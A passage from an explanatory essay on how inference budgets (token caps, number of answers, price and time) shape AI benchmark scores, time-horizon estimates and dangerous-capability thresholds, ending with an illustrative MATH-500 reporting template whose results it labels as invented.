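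Splitting a token budget across several short attempts helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one when the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, this required 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newer models still did better with one long attempt.

### Time horizons

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, so the time horizon took about 37% less time to double.

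AISI attributes this to the number of tokens that long tasks need. Across 78 cybersecurity and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run increased with the time the task would take a person. A fixed token limit therefore stops the longest tasks first. A simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

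Tokens are probably not the only constraint. With 20 times the budget, the measured horizon grew only sevenfold, whereas it would have grown 20-fold if the tokens needed rose in proportion to human time. Each further gain also takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

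### Small models on short math problems

Harder math problems usually need longer answers, so a low token cap mostly cuts off small models' attempts at hard problems. This distorts AIME scores more than GSM8K scores. In the Qwen3.5 tests described earlier, quadrupling the cap more than doubled coverage on AIME 2026.

The gains from millions of tokens are much less likely to transfer to small models. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on GSM8K beyond 1,024 tokens, and even long-reasoning small models usually finish a competition problem within tens of thousands of tokens. The frontier models worked on longer tasks and had tools to check their work on most of the benchmarks where scores kept improving. To use more tokens on a short problem, a small model would usually have to sample more branches, and its accuracy would then depend on the selector. The time-horizon figures don't apply either, because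 the small-model benchmarks contain no tasks that take a person many hours.

Feedback on correctness requires the answer key, so an ordinary user can't get it. Such feedback would also make AIME meaningless under AISI's rules, because with 999 submissions a program that counts upwards could try all but one of the 1,000 possible answers.

Among AISI's benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam is the most similar to short math problems, because models answered without tools and gave short final answers. Scores on it rose greatly when models made separate attempts, which is consistent with the small-model results on coverage. The gain doesn't show that majority voting would raise scores as much, because voting levelled off far below coverage in Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 log.

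Small models also divide a shared token budget poorly among questions, which tests with a separate cap for each question can't show. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models whole exams with one token budget for all the questions. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, largely regardless of how many points each was worth. On exams with 20 questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did substantial work on only 38% of them and Qwen3-8B on 34%. Under a shared budget, a model's score can therefore depend on which questions come first.

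## Setting and reporting an inference budget

A score depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it, so a difference between two models' scores can be attributed to the models only if both ran under the same procedure and budget. Besides N and the token cap, the procedure includes details such as the order of examples in the prompt. Verma put the same five worked examples before each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions and changed only the order of the examples. Across five orders, Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

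Hariri and colleagues write the expected score as a function of the budget B:

$$G(B)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(o_B)\,]$$

Here o_B is the answer that the whole procedure returns within budget B, and U is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average is over questions and random draws. A published accuracy estimates one point on the curve of this average against B, which may stay flat or fall in places as B increases.

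To compare models, an evaluator keeps the questions, grader, selector and budget the same. The prompt is harder to keep the same because each model has its own chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's). Verma distinguishes a controlled comparison, with identical prompts, from an operational one, in which each model gets its own template. The operational comparison is closer to what users experience, but part of the difference between models may come from the templates.

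The cleanest way to compare selectors is to give them all the same stored answers, so that none scores higher because of luckier samples. Hariri and colleagues point out that this design can't measure how much computation early stopping avoids, because every answer has already been generated. A method like KAPPA has to generate its own branches, so a fair comparison gives each complete procedure the same total budget.

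### Units for a budget

"The same total budget" means little without a unit. Hariri and colleagues split the total into the amount used to generate answers and the amount used to evaluate them. Evaluation includes scoring the answers, deciding when to stop and choosing the final one. Discarded branches and warm-up runs also count toward the total. Waiting time and peak memory can't simply be added to it, so they should be reported separately.

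| Unit | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | Comparing selectors on the same stored answers | Answer length, model size, the selector |
| Generated tokens | Splitting one model's budget between length and branches | Model size, the extra cache reading for long answers, the tokens a scorer reads |
| Arithmetic operations | Comparing models of different sizes when arithmetic limits speed | Reading the weights and the cache |
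| Peak memory | Checking whether a procedure fits on a device | How long the procedure runs |
| Time | Estimating how long a user waits | How much hardware was in use, and how well the software used it |
| Price | Comparing offers on a given day | Discounts, profit margins and later price changes |

Suppose a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers of 5,000 tokens each, and either a majority vote or a 7-billion-parameter reward model picks one. Both procedures use the same number of answers (16) and generated tokens (80,000). But scoring the answers with the reward model takes extra computation, and with the same total computation, the majority vote could use 90 answers. A claim that the reward model does better "at the same budget" could refer to either comparison, and the results might differ.

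A budget can also limit either the tokens used on each question or the average across questions. If the average is limited to 8,000 tokens, a procedure that uses only 1,000 on easy questions can use more than 8,000 on hard ones. A cap of 8,000 tokens on every question rules this out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that these two kinds of budget define different curves.

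Generated tokens are the most useful main unit for a small model's inference budget, provided the report also names the model and gives the length of every answer. Readers can then estimate the arithmetic, cache reads and price for their own hardware. They can't calculate the number of tokens from a price or a running time.

### Why a dollar budget ages

Measuring the budget in money puts long answers, reward models and larger models on one scale, but the performance a given sum buys changes over time. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise Epoch AI's research on this in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model reached 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna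 did so for $0.0004 per question.

The 13-fold figure from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) is an average across five benchmarks in math, science and games since 2023. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold per year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

If an evaluator allows one cent per question and repeats the test a year later, then at the average rate of price decline, one cent buys a score that used to cost 13 cents. The improvement may come from better models, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins, and the evaluator can't separate their effects with a budget set in dollars.

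The price of tokens from the same model falls far more slowly than the quality-adjusted price. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The same model's price fell by 0.10 log points per year, or about 10%, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points, or about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

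Even the quality-adjusted figure is much lower than Epoch AI's, which corresponds to about 2.6 log points per year. One likely reason is that Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks it uses. Excluding those flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) moved the index by 0.49 log points per year but hardly changed the ranking of models.

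No single rate can convert an old dollar budget into a current one. A report that gives a price should also give the token counts, the provider and the date.

The best scores can remain expensive even as the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks can distort progress per dollar, since much of the recent progress required models that cost more to run.

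### One common budget

Evaluators usually give every model the same budget, and this is often enough. According to METR's note on capability metrics, it is enough when every model's score levels off early, because the score at any reasonable budget is then close to the score at all larger ones. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed once the cap reached 1,024 tokens. A common budget also prevents comparisons of one model's score from voting with another's from a single try, like the one in the Grok 3 chart.

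Evaluators sometimes choose a low budget on purpose. METR quotes AISI as saying that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on AISI's cyber tasks were too high to calculate time horizons. Similarly, when a small model solves nearly all of MATH-500 with 64 votes, using fewer votes would make it easier to distinguish from its competitors.

The evaluator's choice of inference budget can determine which model scores higher. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B outscores Qwen3-32B with a cap of 256 tokens, but Qwen3-32B scores higher with a cap of 1,024. Both caps are valid because they suit different users.

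Some evaluators avoid choosing a budget by raising each model's budget until its score stops improving. This is a fair measure of what each model can do, but it doesn't help a user with a fixed amount of computation decide which model to run, because one model may level off at 1,000 tokens and another at 30,000. The method also fails when a model's score keeps rising with its budget, as METR points out.

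### A curve over a shared range

Researchers can avoid choosing a single inference budget by reporting a curve of performance across budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of inference computation and comparing generations of models over a large shared range. AISI, the government body where they work, also gives this advice, especially when performance may still be rising. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against computation.

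If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's capability. A score at a single budget doesn't show whether it is still rising. Two models can both score 60% at the chosen budget when one has levelled off and the other is gaining ten points with each doubling of the budget.

Curves also show which model leads at each budget, provided the models are compared using the same budget unit, procedure and amount. Curves that cover different ranges can mislead, since a model tested up to 64 votes will seem to have a higher maximum accuracy than one tested up to 8.

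For small models, a curve need not take much more work than its most expensive point. Suppose five stored answers are 900, 2,100, 3,800, 7,000 and 20,000 tokens long, and all but the third are right. If unfinished answers count as wrong, accuracy is 20% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 40% with 4,096, 60% with 8,192 and 80% with 32,768. One run at the highest cap therefore gives the score at every lower one. In general, with M questions and n stored answers to each,

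$$\text{accuracy}(c)=\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,T_{ij}\le c\ \text{and answer } j \text{ to question } i \text{ is right}\,]$$

where T_ij is the length of the answer. The shortcut works only if the model doesn't know the cap. METR warns that results taken from within one run match separate runs only when the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget still to come. If the prompt mentions the limit, or the software forces a final answer when the limit is near, each cap needs its own run.

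An evaluator can use the same stored answers to compute voting accuracy for every smaller N. They can then vary the number of answers and the token limit together, for example by comparing one answer of up to 32,000 tokens with four of up to 8,000 or sixteen of up to 2,000. Picking the best combination at each budget from the test results would rely on hindsight. Hariri and colleagues require evaluators to choose such settings using separate data.

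Storing 64 answers of 5,000 tokens to each MATH-500 problem requires generating 160 million tokens. That would cost about $10 at the lowest price in Verma's tests, $0.063 per million tokens, although answers this long would cost more per token than Verma's short ones. Frontier models can require a much larger budget. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, six models made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, which would have used 329 billion tokens if every attempt had reached its limit.

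Using at most 100 tasks per benchmark kept measuring the curve manageable but made it less precise. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions and the sampling can be as high as 5 percentage points.

A flat curve also needs careful interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues note that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can create an apparent plateau. With small models, the selector is a common cause. For example, Bay and Yearick's voting curve on MATH-500 levelled off far below coverage.

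The curve can also be read in reverse to find the budget a model needs for a fixed score. METR describes a related measure by Erol and colleagues, the cost of a pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs 2.5 cents per pass, while one that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 3.3 cents. The first model is better value, but only if the user can recognise a right answer and stop there.

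### The strongest affordable effort

To estimate what a determined user could get out of a model, the evaluator uses the best prompts, tools, selectors and sample sizes available. METR's closest equivalent is the score at the highest reasonable expenditure.

Such a score is a poor basis for ranking models because it also depends on how much skill and money went into each evaluation, and it can still be lower than the best a model could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that apply to every benchmark, and describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do.

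A small model's inference budget has to fit the hardware of people who have a reason to use the model. A 1-billion-parameter model looks much stronger with a 72-billion-parameter reward model attached, but anyone who can run the reward model can also run a much larger generator. A more realistic limit might be one hour on a consumer GPU. *ReasonAlloc* measured 40 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090. At that speed, an hour yields 144,000 tokens, or nine answers of 16,000 tokens each.

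The three approaches suit different decisions. A common budget works for a leaderboard of similar models. A developer choosing between models needs the curve, because only the developer knows the budget. A judgement about misuse needs the strongest effort, ideally as the last point on a curve, so that readers can see whether more effort would have helped.

### Low scores and safety thresholds

AI developers and governments use capability tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A score that is too low does more harm here than one that is too high. A model that fails a dangerous task within a small budget may still succeed with a larger one, as AISI found with its simulated network attack.

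A small number of attempts per task leaves the success rate uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task in each feedback condition. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 45% on a task would still fail all five about 5% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can afford K attempts and will notice when one works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 10%, an evaluator who sees only failures needs n attempts, where

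$$n \;\ge\; K\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\;\approx\; 28K$$

For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is more than 2,800 failures in a row. Matching the attacker's budget is therefore far from enough. For expensive tasks, evaluators can't run the required number of attempts, so they have to rely on partial progress or on predictions from smaller budgets. AISI says it is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs.

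Any such result becomes outdated as prices fall. If the cost of an attack fell 13-fold per year, one that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling, which is a reason to doubt that real attacks would get cheaper this quickly. Even so, a developer who rules out a capability because few people could pay for it should repeat the test as prices change.

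AISI has described good practice for setting inference budgets but doesn't yet say how large a budget has to be. It tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how difficult a task a model can solve at each budget and how reliably. It is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. A claim that a model lacks a capability should include the largest budget tested and whether performance was still rising at that budget.

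Some legal thresholds depend only on the computation used in training, not on how many answers people will draw from the model. The EU's AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in its systemic-risk tier, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, assuming six per parameter per token, which is well below both thresholds.

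Inference can make up for less training only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much inference. If the relationship held for a hundredfold cut, the factor would be about 630. MIRI also finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any inference budget, and that smaller models benefit more from extra tokens on easier tasks. Thresholds on training computation are therefore still informative, but they can't replace tests at large inference budgets.

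### Gains beyond the computation used in training

How large an inference budget a test needs depends on whether the model can use more computation than it did in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) separates two cases. Suppose a model learned to reason in chains of at most 100,000 tokens. In the first case, longer chains stop helping at about 100,000 tokens, so a test at that length comes close to the best the model can do in a single chain. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

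A single unusually long training task shouldn't change the classification. Tillman therefore sets the limit C so that 99% of training computation went to tasks that each used no more than C. The ceiling is the multiple of C at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the measured gain beyond C with the gain predicted by a curve f, fitted to results below C:

$$\text{score}(x)=f(C)+p\,[\,f(x)-f(C)\,]$$

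Suppose a model scores 50% at C, and the fitted curve adds 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation. The curve then predicts 60% at ten times C. If the measured score is 56%, the model has gained 6 of the predicted 10 points, so p is 0.6.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 showed little or no extrapolation, and that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. If that is right, evaluations of dangerous capabilities no longer have a natural stopping point. This is a particular problem for outside evaluators, who usually don't know how much computation a model used per task in training.

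The distinction concerns abilities that a model learns, such as long reasoning. Majority voting is applied from outside the model, so training does not limit it, but its accuracy is capped by how often the model's most common answer is correct. The small distilled models in Ghosal and colleagues' tests lost accuracy when forced to keep reasoning, so those tests provide no evidence of compute extrapolation within a single chain.

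### A worked report for MATH-500

The table below shows what a full report could look like for a small model. The results are invented, but the memory and operation counts follow from the model's published size. In this example, the evaluator ran the entire procedure three times with different random seeds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, exact revision, 16-bit weights |
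| Software and hardware | Serving program and version, attention backend, GPU type, batch size |
| Questions and prompt | All 500 problems; full prompt text, including the chat template |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95; no top-k; seeds listed |
| Token cap | 32,768 per answer, chosen on 100 other MATH problems |
| Answer length | Mean 5,000 tokens, median 3,200, 95th percentile 16,000 |
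| Share of answers cut off | 2.0% |
| Number of answers, N | 16 per question, generated separately |
| Grader | Name and version; reads the last box and compares mathematical values |
| Selector | Majority vote; answers without a box don't vote; the earliest branch breaks ties; no valid answer counts as wrong |
| Selector's cost | No second model; counting votes takes negligible computation |
| Total tokens | 80,000 generated per question, 40 million per run |
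| Arithmetic | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per question, excluding attention |
| Peak memory | At most 18 GB for one question: 3 GB of weights and up to 15 GB of cache |
| Single-try accuracy | 83.0% ± 1.2 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 90.0% ± 1.3; separate runs gave 89.4%, 90.0% and 90.6% |
| Budget curve for voting | 83.0% with one answer, 87.8% with four, 90.0% with sixteen |
| At least one of 16 right | 98.2% |
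| All 16 right | 55.0% |

Verma recommends choosing the token cap on a separate set of questions, raising it until few answers reach it and the score is within a preset tolerance. In Hariri and colleagues' tests, 16% of the answers that gpt-oss-20b wrote at its high reasoning setting reached even a cap of 81,920 tokens, while none did at the low setting. A report therefore needs to list the share of unfinished answers separately, whatever the cap is.

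Papers often don't name the software used to run a model. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named this software.

Using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the selector would add 80,000 input tokens and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per question to the reported inference budget, along with 14 GB of memory for weights.

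The ± values are standard errors for a wider population of similar questions, and the spread across separate runs shows the noise on these 500. Hariri and colleagues explain that a report needs both because resampling the questions from one set of stored answers measures the effect of the choice of questions but misses the variation from generating new answers. Each repeat also has to redo the vote, because resampling the final scores can understate the error.

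The last two lines separate what the model can do occasionally from what it does every time. Hariri and colleagues report the whole range between them, as the share of questions with at least t right answers out of k. The strongest of their 20 model set-ups solved over 90% of questions at least once in 80 answers, but solved only 43.33% all 80 times.

An accompanying file should list, for each answer, the question, the answer's length, the extracted final answer and whether it was right. For this example, the file would have 24,000 rows. With this file, other researchers could rebuild the curve at lower caps, try another way of breaking ties, or compare a new model at a matched budget without rerunning the old one.

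Most readers will see the result as a single line in someone else's table. That line should still include the procedure, as in "90.0% ± 1.3, majority vote over 16 answers, 32,768-token cap, 80,000 tokens per question."
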